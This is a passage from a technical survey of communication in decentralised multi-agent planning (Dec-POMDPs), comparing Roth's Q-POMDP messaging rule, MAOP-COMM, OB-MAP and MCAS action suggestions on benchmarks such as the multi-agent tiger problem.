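Choosing the most likely belief is unreliable here. Two leaves tie for the highest probability, 0.29, and the agents would open a different door for each. If they break the tie by a fixed order, they open a door that has an even chance of hiding the tiger, for an expected immediate reward of −15. If they first merge the two leaves whose belief is 0.5, that belief becomes the most likely, with a probability of 0.42, and they listen. Their action therefore depends on whether they compare the probabilities of individual histories or of distinct beliefs. Asmar and Kochenderfer instead use the actions that teammates suggest to rule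 out candidates before choosing.

### How Q-POMDP works

For each joint action, an agent computes its value at every candidate belief, weights these values by the candidates' probabilities and adds them up. With leaves $i$ that have beliefs $b_i$ and probabilities $p_i$, the team performs

$$\arg\max_{\mathbf{a}} \sum_i p_i\, Q(b_i,\mathbf{a}),$$

where

$$Q(b,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_s R(s,\mathbf{a})\,b(s) + \gamma \sum_{\mathbf{o}} \Pr(\mathbf{o}\mid \mathbf{a},b)\,V(b_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o}}).$$

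The first term of $Q$ is the immediate expected reward. In the second term, $b_{\mathbf{a},\mathbf{o}}$ is the joint belief after action $\mathbf{a}$ and observation $\mathbf{o}$, and $V$ is the value of following the centralised policy from that belief. The agents need this one-step calculation because the policy's alpha vectors cover only actions that are best at some belief. When the true belief is uncertain, the best compromise may be an action that is not best at any single belief.

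The immediate reward is linear in the belief, so averaging the rewards over the candidates gives the same result as computing the reward at the average belief. Q-POMDP and the average-belief rule can therefore differ only in the future value they assign to each joint action. On the last step they select the same joint action, unless several tie for best.

For the four leaves of the tiger problem, Roth obtains the following values:

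| Joint action | Q-POMDP value |
|---|---|
| Both listen | 29.200 |
| Both open the same door | 10.081 |
| One opens a door, the other listens | −20.919 |
| They open different doors | −74.919 |

Opening the same door has an immediate expected reward of −15, so the value of 10.081 implies that a fresh start is worth about 25.1 after discounting. The values Roth uses to illustrate coordination errors imply about 16.4, so the two sets of values cannot be compared. Using 16.4, listening is worth about 21.1 and opening the same door about 1.4, so the choice does not change.

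The name Q-POMDP is modelled on Q-MDP, an older rule for single agents that assumes the state will become fully visible after the next action. Q-POMDP assumes that all agents will share their complete observation histories after the next action and keep sharing from then on. Planners also use its values as an upper bound on the reward a decentralised team can achieve, and this bound is tighter than Q-MDP's, according to *Incremental Clustering and Expansion for Faster Optimal Planning in Dec-POMDPs* (2014).

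### What goes wrong without messages

A team that uses ACE-PJB without communicating never opens a door in the tiger problem. The problem is symmetric, so every leaf that favours the left door has an equally likely counterpart that favours the right. The average therefore stays at 0.5 however many times the agents listen, and listening remains the best choice. Such a team scores −9.4 over six steps with a discount factor of 0.9.

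This is an extreme case of a general limitation. If the agents ignore their private observations and send no messages, they perform a sequence of actions fixed in advance, regardless of what happens at run time.

Q-POMDP may not even find the best such sequence, because it assumes that the agents are about to share all their observations. In the numerical example above, it gives (A, A) a value of 9, which is correct if the agents share their observations before guessing. If they don't, (A, A) yields only 5, while (B, B) would yield 7.5.

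Because of the same assumption, the rule assigns no value to building shared knowledge. Suppose one robot has seen which exit is blocked, and the team could move to a place where its teammate would see this too. The move might be very useful for a team that does not communicate, but it has no informational value under Q-POMDP, which assumes that the teammate will learn everything at the next step anyway. Listening to the tiger does have value under the rule, since it produces observations that no agent has yet.

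### When an agent should send a message

Roth's full method, ACE-PJB-COMM, lets an agent bring its private observations into the common information by broadcasting them. An agent does this only if it expects the message to improve the team's next action by more than the message costs. At each step it follows this procedure:

1. It finds the joint action that Q-POMDP selects from the shared tree. This is what the team will do if nobody sends a message.
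2. It makes a copy of the tree, removes the leaves that conflict with its own observations and rescales the remaining probabilities. This is the tree the team would hold after its message.
3. It finds the joint action that Q-POMDP selects from the copy.
4. It computes the value of both actions on the copy. If the new action is better by more than the cost of a message, the agent broadcasts all the observations it has not yet sent.
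5. If it receives a message, it removes the conflicting leaves from the shared tree and repeats the comparison.

The agent uses the pruned copy to value both actions because it has made its observations whether or not it reports them. The shared tree would give it a less accurate estimate of the loss from staying silent.

Suppose agent 1 hears the tiger on the left at the first step. Its pruned copy of the tree has two leaves. One, with probability 0.58, is a joint belief of 0.845 that the tiger is on the left, and the other, with probability 0.42, is a joint belief of 0.5. Opening the right door together would be worth about 24.1 and listening 29.2. The team is already going to listen, so agent 1 does not communicate.

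If it hears the tiger on the left again at the second step, opening the right door is worth 34.219 and listening 32.758. In Roth's example a message costs next to nothing, so the gain of 1.461 is enough and agent 1 broadcasts both sounds. (With the lower value for a fresh start, the gain is only about 0.7. The message is still worthwhile, but would not be if it cost 1.)

The next step depends on what agent 2 has heard. If it has heard one sound from each side, it stays silent and the team opens the right door. If, like agent 1, it has heard the tiger on the left twice, it may send its own message at the same moment, which raises the joint belief to 0.967, and the team still opens the right door. If it has heard the tiger on the right twice, it reports this, the evidence cancels out, and both agents listen again.

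One message can prompt another, so the agents must wait a fixed time before they act. The exchange always ends because an agent sends everything new at once and then has nothing left to send during that step.

### Results with and without well-timed messages

Roth compared this method with a team that shares every observation and a team that sends messages at random. The second team also chooses its actions by Q-POMDP, and it communicates slightly more often than agents that follow Roth's rule. Each score is the average discounted reward over 20,000 trials, with six steps per trial in the tiger problems and ten in the broadcast channel.

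| Problem | Method | Reward | Messages | Observations sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, two agents | Full communication | 7.14 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| | Roth's rule | 5.31 | 1.77 | 5.13 |
| | Random messages | −2.18 | 2.31 | 5.12 |
| Tiger, three agents | Full communication | −3.00 | 15.0 | 15.0 |
| | Roth's rule | −4.93 | 1.78 | 5.01 |
| | Random messages | −7.07 | 2.83 | 6.69 |
| Broadcast channel | Full communication | 5.23 | 18.0 | 18.0 |
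| | Roth's rule | 5.23 | 7.62 | 9.46 |
| | Random messages | 5.26 | 7.74 | 15.35 |

In the two-agent tiger problem, a silent team would score −9.4. Roth's rule therefore recovers about 89% of the gain from full communication, while sending 18% of the messages and sharing 51% of the observations. The random team shares almost the same number of observations but scores 7.5 points lower, so the difference in score comes from when the agents share them.

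Roth attributes the remaining gap to caution. A team with full communication can open a door after one matching pair of sounds, but Roth's agents must listen at least twice before one of them communicates. The extra listen lowers the reward by 2 and delays the treasure, so in six steps Roth's team can open only two doors, while the team with full communication can open three. But Roth's team is less likely to meet the tiger. At its first opportunity to open a door, it picks the right one about 89% of the time, compared with 84% for the team with full communication. Its rewards also vary less, with a standard deviation of 19.8 instead of 27.9.

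The three-agent scores are lower mainly because each agent hears correctly with probability only 0.65. A fully informed team opens a door after one listen only if all three agents hear the same side, which happens 32% of the time, compared with 58% for two agents in the easier version. Roth's rule recovers about 70% of the value of communication in the three-agent version.

In the broadcast channel, two agents share a line that can carry one message at a time. The team earns 1 for each message it gets through, but if both agents send at once, neither message gets through. It makes no practical difference when the agents communicate with each other. An empty buffer receives a new message with probability 0.9 for one agent and 0.1 for the other, so the team does well if the busy agent usually has priority. The random team scores 0.03 more than the one with full communication. Chance is an unlikely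 explanation with so many trials, and an optimal centralised policy could not score lower on average, so the policy Roth used may have been slightly suboptimal for runs of ten steps.

Agents can also communicate less by leaving out observations that no longer matter. In the tiger problem, opposite sounds cancel, and sounds from before a door was opened carry no information about where the tiger is now. Roth's extended method builds a message one observation at a time, always adding the one that most increases the expected gain. With this method, agents in the two-agent tiger problem sent 29% fewer observations without lowering the reward.

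The reduction was 45% in a second problem, where two agents must work out whether they are in Colorado or Wyoming and then meet in the right city. An agent sees a mountain with probability 0.5 in Colorado and 0.3 in Wyoming, and a sign for Pikes Peak with probability 0.15 in Colorado and 0.05 in Wyoming. The sign is more useful to report because it triples the odds of Colorado over Wyoming, while a mountain multiplies them by only 1.7.

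### Replacing the tree with samples

In the two-agent tiger problem, the tree has more than a million leaves after ten steps without a message. Messages prune the tree, but agents that keep hearing the tiger on alternate sides never become confident enough to send a message.

Roth therefore replaces the tree with a particle filter, a fixed number of sampled histories in which likely histories appear more often. At each step, an agent draws histories from the current sample, extends each with every possible joint observation, and draws a new sample of the original size from the extended histories according to their probabilities. All agents must use synchronised random number generators, because otherwise they would draw different samples and might choose different joint actions.

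An agent's message can contain a history that no longer appears in the sample. The agents then compare the reported history with the sampled ones, give more weight to those that an agent with the reported history would consider likely, resample, and write the reported observations into the new sample. They don't simply delete the histories that conflict with the message, because that might leave none.

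With 500 particles, the two-agent tiger team opened the correct door less often than a team with the exact tree. An unlucky draw could also overweight histories in which both agents heard the same side, and the team then opened a door after each agent had heard only one sound. This sometimes led to a higher total. The best total with the exact tree is 21.4, from opening two correct doors after two listens each, while a team that listened only once before the second door could reach 22.9. But the team also opened the wrong door more often. With 5,000 particles, the results came close to those of the exact tree.

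Many of these particles are redundant because different histories often lead to the same belief. Roth still stores histories, since an agent needs them to check which candidates a message rules out. The thesis leaves a more compact representation as an open problem.

### Tests on larger problems

Other researchers later ran Roth's own code on problems with more observations. Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, in *Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication* (2009), found that the exact tree quickly ran out of memory and time, so they used the particle version with 100 particles. They averaged 20 runs for each problem. These are the results for runs of 100 steps:

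| Problem | Reward with full communication | Reward with Roth's method | Steps with communication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 90.6 | 90.0 | 0% |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 24.7 | 14.9 | 78% |
| Box pushing | 880.5 | 296.5 | 60% |
| Soccer on a 2×3 grid | 1,933.6 | 1,441.6 | 31% |
| Soccer on a 3×3 grid | 1,808.2 | 1,044.4 | 71% |

In the meeting problem, the agents communicated in more than three quarters of the steps and still earned only 60% of the reward for full communication. Wu and colleagues warn that agents may send too many messages when the true history is missing from the sample. This could easily happen here. Each agent can receive seven different observations, so two silent steps can produce up to 2,401 joint histories, far more than 100 particles can represent. However, Wu and colleagues also report that adding particles made no substantial difference to the reward,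 so sample size cannot fully explain the result. The lack of a penalty for messages probably raised the rate too, because under Roth's rule agents then communicate for even a tiny expected gain.

Kwak, Yang and colleagues (2010), in *Teamwork and Coordination Under Model Uncertainty in DEC-POMDPs*, tested what happens when the agents' model of the world is slightly wrong. Roth's method did slightly better than their own in the tiger problem, where almost every action needs coordination. It did much worse on a 2×3 grid where two agents walk to a common task and need to coordinate only when performing it. On a larger version with 288 states, Roth's method took more than an hour per trial even with a single particle. Both teams were promoting their own methods, but Roth's thesis also describes the algorithms as computationally infeasible for real robots at the time.

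It is also unclear how much the strict ban on private information helps. In Emery-Montemerlo's BaGA-Comm (2005), each agent acts on the modelled team history that best matches its own, which occasionally causes coordination errors. Wu and colleagues cite results showing that BaGA-Comm and the method with the strict ban perform about equally well in most problems small enough for both.

### The information in silence

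Roth's agents learn from messages but not from silence. After the second listen in the tiger problem, an agent speaks if it has heard the same side twice. If neither agent speaks, each must have heard one sound from each side, and the joint belief is exactly 0.5. The agents could then replace all 16 leaves with a single one, but they keep the whole tree. Roth's example of a tree that outgrows its memory involves agents that hear alternating sounds. These agents could reduce the tree to one belief after every second listen.

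Roth recognises that an agent can learn from a teammate's silence but sees no easy way to do so. The agent would have to go through every history the teammate might have had and work out whether the teammate would have sent a message. To keep the trees identical, it would also have to work out what the teammate infers from the agent's own silence. Xuan and Lesser's agents can draw conclusions from silence more easily, because their decision to synchronise depends only on whether the policy leaves their own action unclear.

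Ignoring silence also biases the team's beliefs. An agent reports its observations only if they would change the joint action, so the team hears about surprises and rarely about confirmations. Suppose the team believes with probability 0.9 that the tiger is on the left. Agent 1 hears it on the right and says so, while agent 2 hears it on the left and stays silent because this supports the planned action. The team's belief falls to 0.79, although it would have stayed at 0.9 if both agents had reported, because their observations cancel. Agent 2 will correct this only if its own observation is enough to change the action again. Roth notes that one could construct problems in which this bias makes the rule no better than sending messages at random. If the agents took silence into account, they would infer from agent 2's silence that it had probably heard nothing surprising, and the bias would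 disappear.

An agent may also communicate too much if it ignores what its teammates would tell it. Becker, Carlin and colleagues (2009) show this in *Analyzing Myopic Approaches for Multi-Agent Communication* with two agents that earn an extra 10 if they collect the same type of data. Agent 1 finds type A or type B with equal probability, and agent 2 is on its way to collect type A. If agent 1 finds type B, a message is worth 10 minus its cost. If agent 2 assumes that agent 1 will never speak, it expects to gain 5 minus the cost from asking, so at a cost of 4 it would ask every time. If it relied on agent 1 to report finding type B, the team would need a message only half the time, at an average cost of 2.

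The agents in this example assume that they can communicate now or never, so they see no benefit in waiting. Roth's agents assume that communication will be free from the next step on, and count only what a message adds to the next action. They can miss cases where two agents' observations would change the action together but not separately. This happens in the tiger problem when both agents hear the tiger on the same side on the first listen. Neither observation justifies a message by itself, so both agents stay silent, even though the two observations together would be enough to act on.

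## Planning online with a limited pool of histories

Roth's agents choose one joint action from common information, so an observation can't influence the team until an agent broadcasts it. Wu and colleagues remove this restriction in their planner MAOP-COMM (Multi-Agent Online Planning with Communication). Its agents still plan from common information alone, but they compute a conditional plan, which lists an action for every history that each agent might have had. Each agent computes the plan for the whole team, then looks up its own history, which its teammates don't know, and performs the action listed there.

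Suppose both agents in Roth's tiger problem have listened three times without communicating, and one step remains. Under Roth's rule they listen again, for a reward of −2. Under a conditional plan, each agent could instead open a door if its three sounds agree, and listen otherwise. Each agent would then open the treasure's door with probability 0.343 and the tiger's door with probability 0.027. Summed over all combinations, including those in which the agents open different doors, the expected reward is about 0.1. After only two listens, the same kind of plan would earn about −8.7, so the agents would agree to listen whatever they had heard.

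### One step of planning

All agents hold identical copies of a pool. The pool contains a set of possible histories for each agent, with a probability and a joint belief for every combination of them. A step proceeds as follows:

1. Every agent extends each joint history in the pool with every joint observation that could follow, and updates its probability and joint belief.
2. Each agent adds its real observation to its own history and checks whether the observation fits the pool. If it doesn't, the agent asks for communication.
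3. If no communication takes place, all agents compute the same conditional plan from the pool.
4. Each agent performs the action that the plan lists for its own history.
5. All agents shrink the pool by merging histories.

Updating the belief requires the joint action, which the agents do not know because it depends on histories they cannot see. The pool therefore stores each joint history together with the actions that the plan assigned to it.

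A plan $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ that agent $i$ performs action $a_i$ after history $h_i$. For joint histories $h$ with probabilities $p(h)$ and joint beliefs $b_h$, its value is

$$V(\pi) = \sum_h p(h) \sum_{\mathbf{a}} \Big(\prod_i \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)\Big)\, Q(b_h,\mathbf{a}).$$

The centralised solution enters through $Q$, the estimated value of a joint action at a joint belief. Wu and colleagues use the Q-MDP rule,

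$$Q(b,\mathbf{a}) = \sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,\mathbf{a}) + \sum_{s'} T(s,\mathbf{a},s')\,V_{\text{MDP}}(s')\Big],$$

where $V_{\text{MDP}}(s')$ is the value of state $s'$ to a team that always sees the state. They compute these values before the run, which takes less time than computing the tighter Q-POMDP values.

With 20 histories and four actions per agent, two agents have $4^{40}$ possible plans, about $10^{24}$, which is too many to compare. The agents instead start from a random plan and use a linear program to improve one agent's part at a time while the other parts stay fixed. The search ends when changing any single agent's part no longer improves the plan. The result can still be poor. For example, two robots that each plan to push a small box may never switch to pushing the large box together, because neither can push it alone. The agents therefore repeat the search from several random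 plans and keep the best result.

Wu (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, proves by an induction like the one for full sharing that the agents' pools stay identical. Only the plan and the broadcasts change the pool, so the agents must also use the same random seed at each step, and every broadcast must reach all of them.

### Keeping the pool small

Without merging, two agents with five possible observations each would have about $10^{14}$ joint histories after ten steps without communication. Wu and colleagues prove that an agent can merge two of its histories without loss if the same plan for the rest of the run is optimal after both. The agent will then respond to every future observation in the same way, so it need not remember which of the two histories it had.

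This condition allows more merging than an older one, which Oliehoek, Whiteson and Spaan proved safe in 2009. The older condition requires two histories to imply the same probabilities for the teammates' histories and the same joint beliefs. In the tiger problem, an agent may have opened the left door in one history and the right door in another. The two histories can differ in probability and so fail the older test, but the same plan is optimal after both because opening either door resets the problem.

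Finding the optimal plan for the rest of the run would require solving the Dec-POMDP itself, so MAOP-COMM compares histories only by the next action. For each agent and each action, it keeps one randomly chosen history among those that led to that action. If an agent's real history is discarded, the agent uses the one kept for the same action.

This rule limits the pool to one history per action and agent. The numbers below follow from the sizes of the test problems, each of which has two agents:

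| Problem | States | Actions per agent | Observations per agent | Most joint histories after merging | Most after the next observation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 4 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 100 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 81 | 5 | 7 | 25 | 1,225 |
| Box pushing | 100 | 4 | 5 | 16 | 400 |
| Mars rover | 256 | 5 | 8 | 25 | 1,600 |
| Soccer, 2×3 grid | 3,843 | 6 | 11 | 36 | 4,356 |
| Soccer, 3×3 grid | 16,131 | 6 | 11 | 36 | 4,356 |

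The tiger problem shows the weakness of comparing only the next action. After one listen, an agent has heard the tiger on the left or on the right. Because the plan has it listen again in both cases, the rule keeps only one of the two histories. If it happens to keep "left" for both agents, the pool contains a single joint belief, 0.845 that the tiger is on the left, even if both agents heard it on the right. At the next step the agents would open the right door together. They would calculate an expected reward of 9.1, but the true value is −15. The version in Wu's thesis reduces this risk by filling free places in the pool with further histories. With three actions there are three places per agent, enough to keep both "left" and "right", but a second listen produces four histories.

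### Detecting an inconsistent pool

Wu and colleagues call two histories inconsistent if their optimal future plans differ. Merging such histories can leave the pool without anything close to the team's real history. The agents can't test for this directly, since they don't know the optimal plans, so each agent looks for a symptom: an observation that should hardly ever occur if the pool is right. Agent $i$ asks for communication if its observation $o_i$ satisfies

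$$\max_{\mathbf{o}_{-i},\,b}\; \sum_{s'} O(o_i,\mathbf{o}_{-i} \mid \mathbf{a},s') \sum_s T(s,\mathbf{a},s')\,b(s) \;<\; \varepsilon.$$

The maximum is over everything the teammates might have observed, $\mathbf{o}_{-i}$, and every joint belief $b$ that the pool pairs with the agent's history. The observation therefore has a probability below the threshold $\varepsilon$ for every combination of the two.

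All agents then broadcast what they have done and seen since they last communicated. They replace the pool with the true joint history and choose the best joint action for the true joint belief.

Roth's agents send a message when it would improve the next joint action. The test in MAOP-COMM checks only whether an observation is surprising, so an agent may report one that doesn't affect the joint action or withhold one that does. In Roth's tiger problem, each pair of opposite sounds, one heard by each agent, has a probability of 0.21 wherever the tiger is. Any sound an agent hears is therefore part of a pair with at least that probability, and at the threshold of 0.01 in Wu and colleagues' experiments, the agents would never communicate.

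Sensor noise can also cause false alarms. In the soccer problems, an agent receives the correct observation with probability 0.9 and each of the ten wrong ones with probability 0.01. If the pool leaves little doubt about the state and the sensors err independently, a joint observation with one error has a probability of at most $0.01 \times 0.9 = 0.009$, just below the threshold. At least one of the two agents receives a wrong observation in 19% of steps. Since the agents communicated in 15% of steps on the small pitch and 27% on the large one, many of their messages may have been false alarms.

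### Results against Roth's method

The next table lists MAOP-COMM's average total rewards alongside the results that Wu and colleagues obtained for Roth's method, again over 100 steps. The Mars rover results come from Wu's thesis. The team with full communication uses the same Q-MDP values as MAOP-COMM but always knows the joint belief.

| Problem | MAOP-COMM without messages | MAOP-COMM | Steps with communication | Roth's method | Steps with communication | Full communication |
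|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcast channel | 90.0 | 90.4 | 0% | 90.0 | 0% | 90.6 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 15.3 | 17.1 | 12% | 14.9 | 78% | 24.7 |
| Box pushing | −16.0 | 442.0 | 12% | 296.5 | 60% | 880.5 |
| Mars rover | 51.2 | 222.9 | 18% | 133.0 | 35% | 325.0 |
| Soccer, 2×3 grid | 1,157.8 | 1,933.9 | 15% | 1,441.6 | 31% | 1,933.6 |
| Soccer, 3×3 grid | 803.6 | 1,679.5 | 27% | 1,044.4 | 71% | 1,808.2 |

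MAOP-COMM earned more reward than Roth's method in five of the six problems while communicating much less. The sixth, the broadcast channel, is too easy to show a difference between them. MAOP-COMM was also faster in soccer, taking 2.5 seconds per step on the larger pitch, compared with 9.5 for Roth's method.

MAOP-COMM's advantage is less clear in short runs. In box pushing, Roth's method was ahead by 85.2 to 67.5 after 10 steps and by 136.8 to 99.3 after 20. Wu and colleagues write that MAOP-COMM did better at 50 steps, but they report a reward of 230.5 for it and 233.3 for Roth's method. MAOP-COMM communicated in 13% of those steps, compared with 71% for Roth's method. The tests had no penalty for communicating, so MAOP-COMM gained no reward for sending fewer messages.

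### Merging errors and heuristic errors

Wu and colleagues did not run the planner with an unlimited pool, so their experiments do not isolate the loss from merging histories. The gap between MAOP-COMM and full communication reflects merging errors, missing information and plans that the local search failed to improve.

The silent team's results in box pushing suggest that errors accumulate in the pool. Its average total reward fell from 31.3 after 10 steps to 7.5 after 20, −8.0 after 50 and −16.0 after 100. The heuristic is the same at every step, so it cannot explain the decline by itself. However, part of the decline may occur because the task restarts in a random state, unknown to the agents, whenever it resets.

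Wu and colleagues attribute the silent team's failure to the one-step lookahead, which performs poorly when agents can choose between small boxes and a large one. Yet the team with full communication uses the same lookahead and earns 880.5. Q-MDP assumes that the state is about to become visible, so it gives no value to actions that would help the agents find out where they are. This error is mild for a team that shares its observations at every step but serious for one that never shares them.

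Testing with an unreliable channel gives more direct evidence of heuristic errors. If the channel is down when an agent detects an inconsistency, the agent continues with the shared plan and tries to communicate again at the next step. The team stays coordinated because all pools remain identical, but it plans from a pool that at least one agent has reason to doubt. *Online planning for multi-agent systems with bounded communication* (Wu, Zilberstein and Chen, 2011), the journal version of the work, reports that the method remains effective when the channel is periodically unavailable.

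Wu's thesis describes such a test in box pushing, with 20 runs per setting. A team that dropped its requests when the channel was down did clearly worse as the channel became less reliable, whereas a team that postponed them earned more as the probability of an outage rose from 0 to 0.4, then less as it rose further. Roth's method, modified to postpone its messages, followed the same pattern but earned less.

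With optimal planning, earlier information could not lower the expected reward, so the rise, if real, probably comes from the planner. Wu suggests that fresh information leads the agents to abandon tasks they could have finished. For example, a robot about to push a small box may learn that its teammate is next to the large one. The optimistic heuristic overestimates the value of the joint task, so the robots switch to it and may then fail to complete it.

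### Planning from one's own observations

Gasparini, Norman and Kollingbaum argue in *Observation-Based Multi-Agent Planning with Communication* (2016) that MAOP-COMM makes too little use of private observations. To keep its pool identical to its teammates' pools, an agent must plan for histories that it knows it has not had, and it cannot use its own observations to judge which histories its teammates are likely to have.

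This objection applies to the limited pool but is too strong as a criticism of the conditional plan. Once the teammates' parts are fixed, the value of an agent's part splits into separate sums, one for each of its histories, so the best action for a history is the best reply to what the teammates would probably do given that history. The limited pool, however, has room for only a few histories. Most of those it keeps did not happen, and it may drop the one that did.

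Gasparini and colleagues propose OB-MAP, a planner in which each agent keeps only joint histories that fit its own observations. The agent predicts each teammate's action by assuming that the teammate will choose the same action in all situations the teammate cannot tell apart, and then picks its own best reply. To limit its pool, the agent sorts the joint histories into 20 clusters and keeps one representative of each. It treats two joint histories as similar only if the joint beliefs and every agent's local beliefs are similar. The agents' pools now differ, so their predictions can be wrong and coordination errors can return.

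An agent communicates when the expected value of knowing the true joint belief, minus the cost $R_c$ of communicating, exceeds the value of its current plan. With joint beliefs $b_k$ and probabilities $p_k$, it estimates the first two terms as

$$V_c = -R_c + \sum_k p_k \max_{\mathbf{a}} Q(b_k,\mathbf{a}).$$

Gasparini and colleagues tested both planners over 100 trials of 100 steps. MAOP-COMM ignores costs, so they subtracted the cost of its messages from its reward afterwards. In their version of the meeting problem, the agents had to meet in one of two corners.

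| Problem | Cost of communicating | MAOP-COMM: reward | MAOP-COMM: steps with communication | OB-MAP: reward | OB-MAP: steps with communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger, two agents | 0 | −62.9 | 24.5 | 207.3 | 36.3 |
| | 5 | −185.3 | 24.5 | −6.7 | 7.6 |
| | No messages possible | −207.0 | 0 | −128.8 | 0 |
| Meeting on a 3×3 grid | 0 | 25.4 | 32.2 | 25.3 | 68.3 |
| | 0.1 | 22.2 | 32.2 | 21.7 | 0.6 |
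| | No messages possible | 15.6 | 0 | 21.5 | 0 |
| Mars rover | 0 | 150.9 | 15.5 | 284.6 | 30.9 |
| | 2 | 119.7 | 15.5 | 222.6 | 15.9 |
| | No messages possible | 43.5 | 0 | 141.9 | 0 |

Without messages, OB-MAP did better than MAOP-COMM in all three problems. In the tiger problem, MAOP-COMM's score of −207 is about what the agents would get by listening at every step.

When messages were free, OB-MAP communicated more often, so part of its lead may come from extra information. The rover problem with a communication cost of 2 is a fairer comparison because both teams communicated in about 16 steps, and OB-MAP still earned 103 points more. In the meeting problem, the planners performed almost equally whenever they could communicate, although OB-MAP almost stopped communicating at a cost of 0.1.

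Using private observations does not help every planner. BaGa-S (Chechetka and Sycara, 2007) also keeps only the histories that fit an agent's own observations. Without messages, it scored 110.0 in the rover problem, compared with MAOP-COMM's 43.5, but 6.9 in the meeting problem, where MAOP-COMM scored 15.6. With two agents, BaGa-S and OB-MAP choose actions the same way, so OB-MAP's higher score of 21.5 in the meeting problem must come from its better choice of which histories to keep.

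With three agents, the two methods also predict teammates differently, because BaGa-S assumes that each teammate knows the joint belief. In a three-agent tiger problem without messages, BaGa-S almost always listened and scored −299.6, while OB-MAP scored −267.5. When messages were free, OB-MAP communicated in 61 of the 100 steps and its score rose to 577.6. The comparison omits MAOP-COMM because the available program could handle only two agents.

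## Inferring a joint belief from suggested actions

In the online planners described so far, agents broadcast their observations. In MCAS (Multiagent Control via Action Suggestions), which Asmar and Kochenderfer presented at the 2026 AAAI conference, after each observation an agent instead tells its teammates only which joint action it would choose for the team. A teammate that knows the sender's policy can work out which beliefs would have led to that choice and use them to estimate the joint belief that the centralised policy needs.

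Asmar and Kochenderfer took the idea from the way people make plans. Someone whose friend suggests a restaurant can infer that the friend believes it is open and reasonably priced. In an earlier method from 2022, they treated a suggestion as an extra observation of the state. That works if the sender's choice depends on the true state, but it becomes less reliable if the sender is unsure what that state is. MCAS therefore uses a suggestion as evidence of the sender's belief.

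### How the algorithm works

Before the run, the planner solves $n+1$ problems for a team of $n$ agents. One is the MPOMDP, whose solution is the centralised joint policy $\tilde\pi$. The other $n$ are the problems used by the "Independent" baseline, in each of which one agent $j$ plans for the whole team from its own observations. Solving agent $j$'s problem gives a policy $\pi^j$, which selects the joint action that agent $j$ will suggest.

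One agent, here agent 1, acts as coordinator. It keeps its own local belief and, for every teammate, a set of local beliefs that the teammate might hold. Each belief in a set has a count. At the start, each set contains only the common starting belief, with a count of 1. Every step then runs as follows:

1. Each teammate $j$ sends the joint action $\sigma^j$ that $\pi^j$ selects at its local belief.
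2. The coordinator deletes every belief that would have led to a different suggestion. It keeps $\{b \in B^j : \pi^j(b) = \sigma^j\}$, where $B^j$ is its set for teammate $j$.
3. If a set still contains more than 200 beliefs, the coordinator merges the closest ones until 200 remain.
4. It takes one belief from each teammate's set and combines them with its own local belief to estimate the joint belief. It does this for every possible combination and merges estimates that are almost identical.
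5. It selects the estimate with the highest count, breaking ties at random, and looks up the joint action in $\tilde\pi$.
6. It broadcasts this joint action, and all agents perform their parts.
7. Each agent updates its local belief with the joint action and its own new observation. The coordinator also replaces each belief in its sets with one new belief for every observation the teammate might have received.

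A new belief's count is its parent's count plus 1. When two beliefs merge, their counts add up.

The agents do not use one another's suggestions to update their local beliefs. Ignoring the suggestions loses some information but keeps the coordinator's task manageable, because a teammate's local belief then depends only on the joint actions, which the coordinator knows, and on that teammate's observations.

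In the tiger problem with a hearing accuracy of 0.85, a suggestion can reveal an agent's exact belief. After both agents listen once, agent 2's belief that the tiger is on the left is either 0.85 or 0.15. An agent that commands the team from its own observations should open a door after a single sound. (If a fresh start is valued at the commander's score of 34.3, opening is worth about 40.4 and listening again about 38.6.) If agent 2 suggests opening the right door, the coordinator can therefore rule out 0.15 and conclude that agent 2's belief is 0.85.

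If the coordinator also heard the tiger on the left, the combined belief is 0.970 and the team opens the right door. If it heard the tiger on the right, the combined belief is 0.5 and the team listens again, although each agent on its own would have opened a door.

Suppose the agents hear opposite sides a second time, with agent 2 again hearing the left. Agent 2's local belief rises to 0.970, while the joint belief stays at 0.5. After a third listen, agent 2's belief is either 0.995 or 0.85. It suggests opening the right door in both cases, so the coordinator cannot tell from the suggestion which belief agent 2 holds. Suppose the coordinator has heard the tiger on the right all three times. If agent 2's belief is 0.995, the joint belief is 0.5 and the team should listen. If it is 0.85, the joint belief is 0.03 and the team should open the left door.

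### Keeping the sets small

Every agent learns the last joint action from the coordinator's broadcast, so the sets grow only with the possible observations. Suggestions can keep the sets small even when agents don't know the last joint action. In an example by Asmar and Kochenderfer, three agents each have two actions and three observations, and agent 1 knows only its own action. A single belief for agent 2 then leads to 12 new beliefs, but the next suggestion eliminates all but two.

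The coordinator merges two beliefs if the absolute differences between their state probabilities add up to less than 0.00001. This threshold mostly removes duplicates, such as the belief after hearing "left, right" and the belief after hearing "right, left".

When a set exceeds the cap of 200, however, the coordinator may have to merge beliefs that differ noticeably. It finds the closest pair, deletes the belief with the lower count, adds that count to the other belief, and repeats. Asmar and Kochenderfer chose the cap to keep their simulations reasonably fast, and the sets exceeded it in only two of their test problems. The cap applies to each teammate separately, so the number of combinations still grows with the team. Three teammates with 200 beliefs each produce eight million combinations.

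Some suggestions give little information about an agent's belief because the same joint action is best at very different beliefs. In a variant called MCAS-α, an agent instead sends the index of the alpha vector with the highest value at its local belief. Several vectors can belong to the same action, and each has the highest value in a single connected region of the belief space, whereas the beliefs that lead to one action may form several separate regions.

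Roth's version of the tiger problem, with an accuracy of 0.7, shows the difference. After one sound, an agent's belief that the tiger is on the left is either 0.7 or 0.3, and its best suggestion in both cases is to listen. But at 0.7, it plans to open the right door if it hears the tiger on the left again, and at 0.3, it plans to open the left door if it hears the tiger on the right again. These plans have different alpha vectors, so the receiver can tell from the index which sound the agent heard. To interpret the index, the receiver needs an identical copy of the sender's policy, with the vectors in the same order.

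### What the algorithm takes for granted

MCAS relies on several conditions:

- Messages are free and always arrive correctly. Each step requires a suggestion from every teammate and then a reply from the coordinator before anyone acts.
- The coordinator knows each teammate's policy. In the experiments, Asmar and Kochenderfer computed all the policies centrally, so the coordinator's copies were exact.
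- All agents start from the same belief, and the coordinator can reproduce their belief updates.
- Each teammate sends the action that its policy selects.
- All agents perform the joint action that the coordinator announces.

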